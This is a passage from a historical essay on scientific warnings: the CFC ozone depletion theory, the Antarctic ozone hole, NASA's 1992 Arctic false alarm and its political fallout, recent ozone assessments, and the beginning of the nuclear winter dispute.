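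The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204* reported that, the night before the House voted, Proxmire charged that the supersonic transport would thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) gives the result of the 18 March vote as 217 to 204. Fear of cancer may have moved a few members in a vote that close, but *The Supersonic Transport* attributes the defeat mainly to spending priorities, and the Senate had already voted against the money in December.

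On the day of the House vote, scientists were meeting in Boulder, Colorado, to review what a fleet of these aircraft would do to the stratosphere. One speaker reported that nitrogen oxides from the exhaust had no significant effect on ozone. Harold Johnston, a Berkeley chemist who had spent his career studying nitrogen oxides, did a rough calculation on the spot and got an ozone loss of about 50%. A former student of Johnston's, quoted in *Harold S. Johnston* (Somorjai, 2016), recalled that the results differed because the speaker had entered the wrong rate for one of the reactions.

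Johnston sent a paper to the journal *Science*, and somebody leaked a draft to the New York Times. The draft warned that the extra radiation could blind people. The published version, in August 1971, estimated an ozone loss of between 3 and 23%, depending on how the exhaust spread through the stratosphere. Congress had already cancelled the aircraft. In September it set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, with $21 million, to study the effects of supersonic exhaust. Johnston (2001), in *Harold Johnston Festschrift*, calls the programme a direct result of his article and the publicity others gave it. Lambright describes it as all that the Department of Transportation could salvage from the cancelled project. Both may be true, since the department could use Johnston's warning to justify new research after losing its aircraft.

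Scientists' first verdict on Johnston was favourable. Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972) reported that a National Academy of Sciences panel had found his conclusions credible. Brian Martin later argued in *The Bias of Science* that Johnston had chosen technical assumptions that pushed his argument, though Martin admitted to pushing his own argument too. Senator Barry Goldwater was harsher, accusing the scientists who opposed the aircraft of using "scare techniques".

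The forecast did not last. Modellers' estimates for a supersonic fleet changed from an ozone loss to an ozone gain in 1977 and back to a loss in 1980. After 1985, when they added reactions on the surfaces of particles, the calculated loss fell almost to zero. But the funding that followed the forecast had paid for the first measurements of nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, and it was supporting ozone research two years before the warning about spray cans.

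### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams. A General Motors chemist discovered them in 1928. They replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire, and chemists considered them nearly perfect because they hardly reacted with anything.

In January 1972 F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, learned that the British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air. The amount was about equal to everything the industry had ever produced. Rowland wondered what would happen to the gases, and in 1973 he invited Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, to find out. Neither had a background in atmospheric chemistry. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

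Their argument starts with the very stability that made CFCs useful. The gases do not break down in the lower atmosphere or dissolve in rain, so they stay in the air long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Above about 25 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light strong enough to split them, and each molecule releases a chlorine atom. The free atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO):

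Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Single oxygen atoms (O) are also present in the stratosphere, because sunlight splits oxygen molecules. When chlorine monoxide meets one of them, it gives up its oxygen:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. They also remove an oxygen atom that could have joined an oxygen molecule to make new ozone. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the cycle. It stops only when it forms a less reactive compound such as hydrogen chloride, which can sink back into the lower atmosphere. Rowland and Molina calculated that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules before this happened. In *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere more cautiously put the number in the thousands.

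Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so chlorine reduces the amount in the stratosphere to a lower level, where production and destruction balance again, rather than removing it all. CFCs also take years to rise to the stratosphere. The task force expected that if all releases stopped at once, ozone would keep falling for about a decade and then take a century or more to recover. Waiting for clear damage before acting would therefore mean accepting further damage.

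Rowland and Molina at first assumed they had made a huge mistake. Rowland's wife remembered asking him one night in the autumn of 1973 how the work was going. He told her it was going very well, but that he thought it meant "the end of the world".

### From Nature to the newspapers

The *Nature* paper drew little response for three months. In September 1974 Rowland and Molina held a press conference at the American Chemical Society's meeting in Atlantic City, and Rowland warned that the world could lose 10% of its ozone layer within 50 years. Newspapers across the country ran the story, according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of Rowland. He called for a ban on CFCs and repeated the call to reporters, Congress and half a dozen state legislatures for more than a decade.

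The two chemists had followed the norm of presenting a claim to other specialists before taking it to the public. Rowland was unusual in that he then recommended a policy. He saw speaking out as a citizen's duty, and said that "no one else is going to".

Television and magazines spread the warning quickly. That autumn, in an episode of *All in the Family*, one of the most popular comedies in the United States, a young husband told his wife that her hairspray was destroying the ozone. In April 1975 the New Yorker published a long article on CFCs by Paul Brodeur, the journalist who later warned about power lines. But no book did for the warning about CFCs what *Silent Spring* had done for the one about pesticides. The best-known popular account, *The Ozone War* by Lydia Dotto and Harold Schiff, came out in 1978, too late to influence the decision on spray cans. Television and magazines probably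 made a technical paper familiar to people who bought hairspray, but news reports and Rowland's testimony had already brought it to legislators.

### NASA's money and the Space Shuttle

After Senate hearings in December 1974, Senator Frank Moss said that perhaps no more than a hundred scientists in the world were working on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. His count was a guess, and it left out many people in neighbouring subjects, since the research programme on supersonic exhaust had involved nearly a thousand scientists. Still, it suggests that few specialists could test Rowland and Molina's idea.

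In June 1975 Congress directed NASA to run a comprehensive research programme on the upper atmosphere. NASA received $7.5 million for this research in fiscal 1976 and $11.6 million in fiscal 1977. Congress also provided $115.5 million for satellite development. By the early 1980s the programme received $20 million to $30 million a year, not counting satellites, and NASA controlled about 70% of federal spending on ozone research.

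The warning about spray cans does not explain all of this. Federal agencies were already spending about $14 million on stratospheric research in fiscal 1975, before NASA's new programme began, and NASA had its own reason to want the research. In 1973 a report commissioned by the agency found that the Space Shuttle, then in development, would release chlorine in the stratosphere. Managers at the Johnson Space Center tried to suppress the report until NASA headquarters overruled them. The agency's leaders had watched critics attack the supersonic airliner over ozone, and they feared the same for the Shuttle. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, set up an office to study the problem and ordered his officials to take stratospheric research more seriously.

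A memo from late 1974 records a conversation between officials of NASA and the National Science Foundation about which agency should lead a new ozone programme. It notes that NASA had "considerable interest and motivation because of the Shuttle chlorine problem". The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also wanted to lead the programme and had written to Congress to offer.

The Shuttle would therefore probably have brought some money into ozone research even if Rowland and Molina had never published. But their warning about CFCs seems to have determined how much money came and how soon. The Senate held hearings three months after the press conference, when Congress was deciding whether to regulate CFCs, pay for research, or do both. Lambright observes that the two parties could agree on research much more easily than on regulation.

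CFC manufacturers also paid for research, starting in 1972, two years before the warning, and greatly expanded the effort afterwards. In 1975 the task force expected 19 producers worldwide to spend $3.75 million to $5 million over three years. By February 1986 they had spent about $18 million, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Ongoing and Planned Research Programmes* (1986). The companies hoped to show that their products were safe, but the money also went to university scientists and paid for instruments and models that anyone studying ozone could use.

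### The first assessments and the spray-can ban

The federal task force was the first official body to report on CFCs. It brought together a dozen departments and agencies in January 1975 and finished in June. Its members had no direct measurements of ozone loss, but they noted that several scientists had calculated the effect independently and that the results agreed to within about a factor of two. They estimated that CFCs had already destroyed 0.5 to 1% of the ozone layer and would eventually destroy about 7% if releases continued at the 1972 rate.

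Scientists could not check these figures by measuring ozone in the atmosphere, because it varies naturally by day, season, year and latitude. In the northern hemisphere it had apparently risen by 5 to 10% between 1955 and 1970. The task force thought ozone would have to stay 5 to 10% below normal for several years before scientists could blame human activity with any confidence. The effect on health was clearer. For each 1% of ozone lost, the task force expected about 6,000 more cases a year of the less dangerous types of skin cancer among light-skinned Americans, with a range from 2,100 to 15,000. Doctors were then diagnosing about 300,000 cases a year.

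The task force called CFCs "a legitimate cause for concern". It recommended restrictions, which could take effect by January 1978, if the National Academy of Sciences reached the same conclusion. The Academy's September 1976 report also predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 7%, with a wide range of uncertainty. Its scientists accepted that some regulation would probably be necessary but thought the government could wait up to two years for better measurements.

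In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Lambright says that Congress imposed the ban, while the Los Angeles Times credits the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The newspaper's account fits the law better. In 1975 the task force had pointed out that the FDA could already regulate propellants in food, drugs and cosmetics, and the EPA those in pesticide sprays. No agency had authority over car air conditioners or industrial refrigeration, so the task force urged Congress to pass the Toxic Substances Control Act, a bill covering harmful chemicals in general. Congress passed it in 1976, widening the agencies' powers, and the agencies then wrote the rules that banned the sprays.

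The ban came four years after the *Nature* paper, whereas the United States took ten years after *Silent Spring* to end most uses of DDT. Spray cans were an easy target. They accounted for about half of American CFC production, and more than 90% of that half went into personal products such as hairspray and deodorant, which companies could also sell as sticks or with hand pumps. Shoppers may have started to avoid spray cans before the government acted, because aerosol sales fell 5 to 10% in 1974 after years of growth. But Rowland's press conference took place in September, so it can explain only part of that year's decline.

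NASA's research contributed little to the ban, since its programme was only three years old. Agencies acted on a theory that experts found convincing but nobody had yet confirmed by measuring ozone. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams, and world production of CFCs fell only briefly before it began to rise again.

### Why the predicted losses rose and then fell

The Academy published three more assessments over the next eight years. Each estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC releases continued at roughly the same rate.

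| Assessment | Predicted eventual ozone loss |
|---|---:|
| Federal task force, 1975 | about 7% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | about 7% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | about 16.5% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1982 | 5–9% |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 2–4% |

The basic cycle of chlorine and ozone stayed the same throughout. Johnston attributes the swings in predicted ozone loss to the discovery of new compounds in the stratosphere and to better measurements of reaction rates. In 1976, for example, scientists realised that chlorine monoxide could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Chlorine bound in this compound cannot attack ozone, so predicted losses fell for a time.

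In 1977 laboratory researchers found that a reaction between hydrogen compounds and nitric oxide was much faster than expected. This reaction produces hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so estimates of ozone loss went up. Around 1980 new measurements showed that other reactions remove hydroxyl faster than expected, which left more chlorine in harmless forms, and the estimates came down. The same revisions explain much of the reversal in the forecasts for supersonic aircraft, because nitrogen oxides also take part in these reactions.

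The predicted ozone loss fell from 16.5% to perhaps 3% in five years. Chemists see estimates that change with new measurements as a sign that the research is working, but to officials and newspaper readers the scare seemed to be wearing off. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, finds that scientists took the warning very seriously at first but also became less concerned as the predicted losses shrank and ozone measurements showed no clear decline, although several groups kept working on chlorine.

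Meanwhile, the Reagan administration put new CFC rules on hold in 1981, and companies that had been considering substitutes relaxed. That year Donald Heath, a NASA satellite researcher, told the Environmental Protection Agency that his data showed a 1% loss of ozone worldwide. Officials there called his views "mildly suggestive", and Heath let the matter drop. In 1984 even Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research and believed the threat was real, sided with industry and supported delaying further restrictions until scientists knew more.

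Research funding continued throughout this period. The administration opposed new rules but thought the government should pay for basic science, and in 1984 it approved a new satellite for studying the upper atmosphere, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Doubts about the size of the danger had made the warning less credible, but the field was still seen as legitimate.

The manufacturers' 1986 report shows that the question was still open. Two university teams had analysed measurements from 36 ground stations, and neither found a statistically significant change in total ozone up to 1984. The industry stressed this result. But in other work that the manufacturers supported, university and government scientists had found that ozone between 34 and 43 kilometres up fell by about 0.3% a year from 1970 to 1981, a statistically significant decline. This range included the layer where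 models predicted the largest percentage loss from chlorine. Total ozone could stay almost level because most ozone lies lower down. Nine months before the report, British scientists had reported severe losses over Antarctica, which no model had predicted.

### What speaking out cost Rowland

CFC manufacturers had more to lose than pesticide makers had in 1962. In the mid-1970s CFCs were an $8 billion industry, and companies estimated that a million American jobs were connected with the gases, though only about 4,000 of those jobs involved making them. Right after the press conference, the manufacturers' trade association and DuPont, the largest producer, called Rowland and Molina's theory "purely speculative". Manufacturers also suggested that volcanoes were a more likely cause of any ozone loss.

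In 1975 DuPont bought full-page newspaper advertisements promising to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The promise sounded reasonable and put the burden of proof on the scientists. DuPont did not agree to phase out production until March 1988, after a NASA report found that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3% since 1969.

Other attacks were personal. In August 1977 the president of an aerosol manufacturer suggested that the KGB's "Ministry of Disinformation" had orchestrated the criticism of CFCs, much as Velsicol had hinted at a communist plot behind *Silent Spring*. Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on ozone in 1975 and 1976, recalled that industry witnesses tried to make Rowland look like an oddball with a crazy scheme. Company officials often followed him to his talks and asked hostile questions. Organizers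 of some professional meetings invited him to speak about CFCs and then quietly withdrew the invitation.

His standing as a chemist survived these attacks. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, and he won several of the country's main chemistry prizes over the next ten years. In 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal research grants. He lost influence mainly with decision-makers. After 1978, government and industry panels rarely invited him, and a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency said there had been pressure to exclude him from meetings or to balance him with an industry scientist.

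Rowland's critics gave reasons beyond money. Kevin Fay, who lobbied for CFC producers and users, asked of Rowland's advocacy, "does that color your scientific judgment?" Igor Sobolev, a consultant to Kaiser Aluminum, said that Rowland was impatient with people who disagreed and could be very sarcastic. At one scientific meeting, Rowland called a rival explanation for the Antarctic losses "the tooth fairy theory". His manner may have lost him some invitations, but Fay and Sobolev both worked for the industry he was trying to put out of business.

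Rowland was still seen as an advocate even after the NASA report had largely vindicated him. In March 1988 a reporter for public television's evening news programme invited him to discuss ozone with an environmentalist and someone from DuPont. A DuPont manager complained that the discussion would only set environmentalists against business, and suggested replacing either Rowland or the environmentalist with a "true, objective scientist", Robert Watson. The programme dropped Rowland and invited Watson, who had just chaired the NASA panel on ozone loss, on which Rowland had also served. Seven years later Rowland and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had worked out how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone.

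## The Antarctic ozone hole and the Arctic hole that did not appear

The British Antarctic Survey had ozone records from its Halley station going back to 1957. In 1982 a team led by Joseph Farman found that more than 20% of the ozone above the station had disappeared. Farman distrusted the figure at first, because models predicted only a gradual loss. But in October 1983 ozone at Halley fell below 200 Dobson units for the first time. (One unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.) Farman's paper named CFCs as the cause. He had it peer-reviewed before he told the public anything, and *Nature* published it in May 1985.

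*What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017), a post on the blog RealClimate, explains that NASA had kept the same evidence, although a popular story says its computers threw it away. NASA's software flagged satellite readings below 180 units as suspect, since nobody had ever observed a value under 200. When NASA scientists began processing the October 1983 data in August 1984, they noticed how many readings were flagged. They checked them against ground measurements from the South Pole, which showed about 300 units, but those were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its own figures enough to submit them to a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first. Farman's group had written to NASA, but the letter went to the wrong people. Gavin thinks other researchers would soon have found the loss without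 Farman, with a similar effect on the treaty talks.

The word "hole", which Rowland had coined some months earlier, reached the public in November 1985, when the New York Times reported on NASA's satellite maps. Television news then showed the coloured maps repeatedly, and viewers could watch an area the size of the continental United States grow and change. The image lasted into the 1990s, when research cited by the sociologist Reiner Grundmann in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002) found that Americans understood the greenhouse effect mainly as part of the ozone hole.

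### Why the models missed it

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, strong circular winds called the polar vortex isolate the air over the continent. The air becomes so cold, below about −78°C, that thin clouds of ice particles form. Reactions on the particles turn the two harmless compounds into chlorine gas. They also trap nitrogen in the ice as nitric acid, so it cannot bind the chlorine again. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which react with ozone to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). A cycle then begins:

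ClO + ClO → ClOOCl

ClOOCl + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

Each round destroys two ozone molecules and leaves two molecules of chlorine monoxide to start again. Unlike the cycle Rowland and Molina described in 1974, this one needs no single oxygen atoms. The earlier models included only reactions between gases, so they could not predict the reactions on ice. Susan Solomon of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Rowland and two colleagues proposed the role of the clouds in 1986.

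### What governments knew in September 1987

| Date | Research | Governments and industry |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman's team reports the Antarctic loss | |
| January 1986 | NASA and its partners issue an international assessment | |
| August–September 1986 | Solomon leads a first expedition to Antarctica | |
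| December 1986 | | Treaty talks resume in Geneva |
| August–September 1987 | A second expedition flies aircraft into the hole | Governments agree the Montreal Protocol on 16 September |
| October 1987 | Expedition leaders announce strong evidence against CFCs | |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses in the Northern Hemisphere | The US Senate ratifies the treaty, and DuPont promises to stop making CFCs |

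When the talks resumed, scientists still had three explanations for the hole: chlorine from CFCs, air currents that carried ozone-poor air upwards, and the solar cycle. Solomon's 13-member team favoured chlorine. Because the public was alarmed, she held a press conference from Antarctica before the team had published, and said they suspected "a chemical process". Industry and many scientists who preferred the air-current explanation thought this premature. She proved to be right, but in November 1986 her critics could fairly say that the evidence was incomplete.

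The second expedition cost $10 million and involved about 150 scientists and support staff. NASA used a converted spy plane, the ER-2, that could fly 13 miles up. James Anderson, a Harvard chemist, adapted an instrument for the plane to measure chlorine monoxide. The flights showed that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, which the chlorine theory had predicted but the weather theory had not.

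Robert Watson of NASA and Daniel Albritton of NOAA took preliminary results to Montreal. The delegates agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century without waiting for the final results, and to revise the treaty if new evidence justified it. By then scientists broadly accepted that CFCs released chlorine in the stratosphere and would eventually reduce ozone, but they had not yet agreed on the cause of the hole.

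They had also not agreed that ozone was falling elsewhere. Donald Heath, the NASA researcher whose 1981 warning had come to nothing, told Congress that ozone had fallen 4% worldwide in seven years. Watson testified that the evidence did not support this, and set up the Ozone Trends Panel, with 100 scientists from several countries, to settle the question. In March 1988 the panel concluded that Heath's satellite instruments had deteriorated, but that ground stations did show losses of 1.7 to 3% in the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont's promise followed, thirteen years after its newspaper advertisements. The company had other reasons too, since the treaty already required deep cuts and manufacturers were competing to sell substitutes.

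### Scientific consensus or public alarm?

Many people credit the treaty to a united scientific community, and to Watson in particular. In the early 1980s six bodies, including NASA, the European Community and the British government, issued separate reports on ozone. Watson told Grundmann that industry and others paid more attention to the reports' differences than to what they had in common. He persuaded other American agencies, two United Nations bodies and a West German agency to sponsor a single assessment, and involved about 150 scientists from 11 countries. He invited some of them mainly to raise interest in their home countries, and so that nobody could dismiss the result as American research.

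Grundmann accepts that governments used the assessments to justify controls on CFCs, but doubts that the assessments drove the decision. He gives more weight to public concern and to a network of campaigners that included scientists who openly called for controls, as Rowland had since 1974. American negotiators used the media to raise expectations that reluctant European delegations would have to meet. American environmentalists campaigned so effectively in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

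In Washington, public ridicule also weakened the opponents of controls. President Reagan's science adviser wanted to wait for more certainty, while the head of the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to ban 95% of CFC production. In May 1987 newspapers quoted the Interior Secretary, Donald Hodel, as saying that people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and suntan lotion. Environmentalists came to press conferences wearing all three. Congress held hearings, and the administration settled on a 50% cut, which governments adopted in Montreal.

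The timing supports Grundmann's account of the 1987 treaty. Governments would not accept any controls in March 1985, but many more of them were willing to by December 1986. Watson's assessment appeared in between, but it contained little about the hole, and its models predicted a global ozone loss of only 5 to 8% by the end of the twenty-first century. The hole is a better explanation for the new urgency, and experts did not agree on its cause until after the treaty.

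Grundmann's case is weaker for continental Europe. In the weeks before Montreal, the German press carried two reports on the subject, compared with eight in the New York Times alone, yet the European Community agreed to the cuts. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who took part in the talks, left open whether American publicity or the Europeans' own rethinking had changed their position.

Scientific consensus explains more of the policy that followed. In early 1989, a year after the trends panel reported, the European Community decided to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Measurements also caused much of the public alarm. Rowland had made little headway after the spray-can ban until Farman's data and NASA's maps appeared.

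The discovery also brought money. Watson estimated that NASA spent $100 million on ozone research in 1987, including satellites. The $750 million Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite, which NASA launched in September 1991, was not a result of the discovery, because it had already been approved in 1984.

### The warning of February 1992

NASA and its partners began a second expedition to the Arctic in October 1991. On 20 January 1992 the ER-2 took off from Bangor, Maine, and flew into the polar vortex, which had drifted unusually far south. Its instruments measured chlorine monoxide at 1.5 parts per billion, the highest level anyone had measured at either pole. The normal summer level at middle latitudes is about 0.02. The new satellite had also found high levels over northern Europe, including above London and Moscow. In sunlight, such concentrations could destroy at least 1% of the ozone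 each day.

The expedition's leaders argued over whether to wait until the project ended two months later before speaking publicly. If a hole opened in the meantime, people would have had no warning. After an earlier expedition, the researchers had adopted a rule that press releases and testimony to Congress should leave out anything they still disagreed about. NASA set the rule aside. Some project members did not know a news conference was coming, and others had been told not to talk to reporters.

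On 3 February Anderson and Michael Kurylo, who had taken over NASA's ozone research, told reporters that a northern ozone hole was "increasingly likely" and that a loss of 30% by March was possible. Kurylo said that "everyone should be alarmed", and Anderson called for faster controls on CFCs.

The press made the warning more frightening. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes and Not Just Over the South Pole* put the possible loss at 40% and said that "danger is shining through the sky". Much further down, it explained that no hole would form that year if the vortex broke up before the sun returned. A New York Times editorial suggested that the ozone layer might be thinning above President George H. W. Bush's summer home in Kennebunkport, Maine. Senator Al Gore, who was pushing for a faster end to CFCs, talked of a "hole over Kennebunkport". A Greenpeace spokeswoman said that if the phenomenon ever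 spread, it could be "the final curtain call for life on the planet".

Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and on 11 February Bush ordered American manufacturers to stop nearly all production by the end of 1995 instead of 2000. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the senators as "spooked by NASA". The warning probably changed the date. Republicans had defeated Gore's bill for a faster phase-out only three months earlier, and Bush's science adviser called officials together because of the news conference. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency already wanted to move faster, the White House chief of staff who had opposed this had recently left, and manufacturers said they could speed up their work on substitutes.

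The weather had already begun to change when Kurylo and Anderson spoke. The American Institute of Physics' *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) reports the expedition's findings that the stratosphere warmed in the second half of January and the ice clouds disappeared. In an average Arctic winter, it is cold enough for such clouds off and on over 68 days, but that winter it was only 39. When the satellite could next observe the vortex, in February, chlorine monoxide had fallen below 1 part per billion.

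The scientists calculated that ozone between 16 and 17 kilometres up fell by about 20% that winter, and average levels across the Northern Hemisphere were the lowest in 13 years of satellite records. Researchers also had reason to expect that the Arctic's milder temperatures and weaker vortex would keep losses less severe than in the Antarctic. A warning of serious but partial depletion would have held up much better than one of a "hole".

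### How much the false alarm cost NASA

By early March NASA's scientists could see that no hole was forming. Some members of the expedition urged the agency to publish an update, but a spokesman said it would wait until it had "a complete story to tell". NASA withdrew the warning on 30 April. Arlin Krueger, who tracked NASA's ozone maps, had meanwhile told reporters that there was no hole over Kennebunkport and never had been. NASA had not predicted one there, although many people thought it had.

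Some of the harshest criticism came from other government scientists. Melvyn Shapiro, a NOAA meteorologist, spoke of "Chicken Little research" and said the ozone issue was "purely money". NOAA colleagues who worked with NASA demanded an apology and got one. David Hofmann, also of NOAA, complained that NASA had not told the public that the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo might have made the year unusual. His complaint was reasonable in February, but the expedition later found that volcanic particles had had little effect on Arctic chemistry. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and the Wall Street Journal called the reversal "another blow" to the agency's credibility. Carl Sagan had been similarly embarrassed a year earlier, when his forecast about the Kuwait oil fires proved wrong.

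NASA was more careful the next winter, although the evidence was in some ways worse. Chlorine monoxide stayed abundant until early March 1993, well after it had declined in 1992. In *Ozone destroying chlorine exist longer this year than last*, a release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the scientist Joe Waters said, "We do not see an obvious Arctic ozone hole." He only asked whether the damage had spread thinly over a wide area. One release cannot prove that NASA had adopted a new policy, but Lambright also describes the agency's ozone work as continuing with a lower profile.

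There is little or no evidence that the false alarm led to a loss of funding. The budget for NASA's planned Earth Observing System, a set of satellites for studying the planet, fell from $11 billion to less than $8 billion for the rest of the decade. But the White House and Congress had started to shrink the system before a new NASA administrator arrived in April 1992, and they were cutting costs across the agency. NASA chose to keep measuring ozone in the meantime. Watson and Albritton won awards from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and in October 1993 Watson moved to a senior post at the White House.

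The effect on trust is harder to judge. NASA clearly lost some trust among rival scientists and conservative editors, but editorials are a poor guide to what the public thought.

### The opposition of the 1990s

Ozone became a more partisan subject. In October 1992 Bush, who had brought forward the phase-out that February, mocked Gore as "Ozone Man" while campaigning. He said that if Gore won, Americans would be "up to our necks in owls" and out of work (Salon, 2023). In December 1994 NASA announced that three years of satellite data had ruled out volcanoes and sea spray as the main source of chlorine in the stratosphere. The magazine 21st Century accused the agency of trying to end the debate too early.

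Republicans took control of both houses of Congress in 1995. Robert Walker, the chairman of the House science committee, questioned whether NASA was using its research on the Earth to justify political views, and threatened the agency with a large budget cut. In September John Doolittle, a California Republican, introduced a bill to delay the American ban on CFCs from 1996 to 2000.

At the House hearing on ozone that month, Watson testified that there was "absolutely no doubt" that human activity had caused the problem. Two scientists, Sallie Baliunas and Fred Singer, disputed his account. Baliunas represented the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington research organisation. Singer had been among the scientists calling in the 1970s for a middle way between complacency and panic. A few weeks later Rowland, Molina and Crutzen won the Nobel Prize for the chemistry behind the ban.

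Doolittle's bill did not become law, and most of the proposed cuts to NASA's research failed too. In 1996 a review that Congress had requested from the National Research Council strongly endorsed the Earth Observing System and rejected the charge that politics drove it. The opponents got a hearing and plenty of press coverage, but they did not change the policy.

Some critics still bring up 1992. In December 2025, an article about the recovery of the ozone layer on the conservative website Townhall reproduced a post in which a social media user discussed the Kennebunkport story and wrote that "they ALL have been lying for decades".

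### The 2022 and 2026 assessments

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme now sponsor an ozone assessment every four years, continuing the kind of joint report Watson organised. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 assessment's forecast that, if current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

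The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to this recovery, because weather still affects the hole as much as it did in 1992. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributed its size to the weather and said that the long-term recovery was still on track.

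One remaining problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of these chemicals to escape and their production to decline. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions have been larger than expected. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) also reports a WMO warning that the world is losing the ability to track the recovery.

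Hundreds of scientists have worked on the newest assessment, which also considers what would happen to ozone if people put particles into the stratosphere. The final author meeting was in Geneva in July 2026. The executive summary has been released, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

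## How nuclear winter was announced and how scientists judged it

In the early 1980s the editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, asked Paul Crutzen to write about how a nuclear war would damage the ozone layer. Nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, and Crutzen had worked out how these gases destroy ozone. The journalist Jonathan Schell had recently argued in the *New Yorker* that a nuclear war could end human life, mainly by destroying the ozone layer. But the model Crutzen ran with the chemist John Birks showed little ozone loss, because the superpowers had replaced many of their largest bombs with smaller warheads, whose fireballs carry less gas into the stratosphere.

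Brian Martin, the critic of Harold Johnston's ozone research, studied the nuclear winter dispute in 1988. He recounts that Crutzen and Birks happened to think about smoke, and that their rough calculations suggested smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere for weeks. They published this result in June 1982 but did not calculate how cold the ground would become.

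Five American scientists took up that question. Carl Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon had studied a dust storm that covered Mars in 1971 and calculated how much it cooled the planet's surface. They later applied the same methods to volcanic eruptions on Earth. Richard Turco, a specialist in the effects of nuclear weapons, and Thomas Ackerman joined them to study nuclear war. Their study became known as TTAPS, after the authors' initials, and Turco coined the term "nuclear winter".

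### From burning cities to a colder Earth

The heat of a nuclear explosion above a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by breaking gas pipes, fuel tanks and electrical wiring. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) estimates that one 400-kiloton warhead, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could burn 300 to 500 square kilometres. Burning oil, plastics and asphalt produces far more soot per kilogram than burning wood.

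Large fires send sooty smoke several kilometres up. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air. The warm air rises and carries the smoke higher, a process called lofting. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but hardly any rain forms in the stratosphere, so smoke that gets there can stay for months or longer.

Soot cools the ground because it absorbs visible sunlight strongly but lets much of the ground's infrared heat escape to space. Explosions at ground level also throw up fine dust, which cools the surface less than soot does because it mostly scatters sunlight instead of absorbing it. The dust can make the cold last longer, though.

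Optical depth, τ, measures how much light the smoke absorbs. When the sun is overhead, the fraction of light that gets through is e^−τ, which is 37% at an optical depth of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3. Because the relationship is exponential, a modest error in the estimated amount of smoke can make a large difference to the predicted darkness below.

### Two wars with almost the same winter

TTAPS ran several dozen war scenarios, two of which received most of the attention. It measured each war's explosive force in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. The temperatures below come from *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article in Reason by the physician Howard Maccabee, and the other figures come from Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983).

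| | Baseline war | Attack on cities only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total explosive force | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Share of force exploded at ground level | 57% | 0% |
| Share of force used on urban or industrial targets | 20% | 100% |
| Time that average land temperatures stay below freezing | about 3 months | about 2 months |

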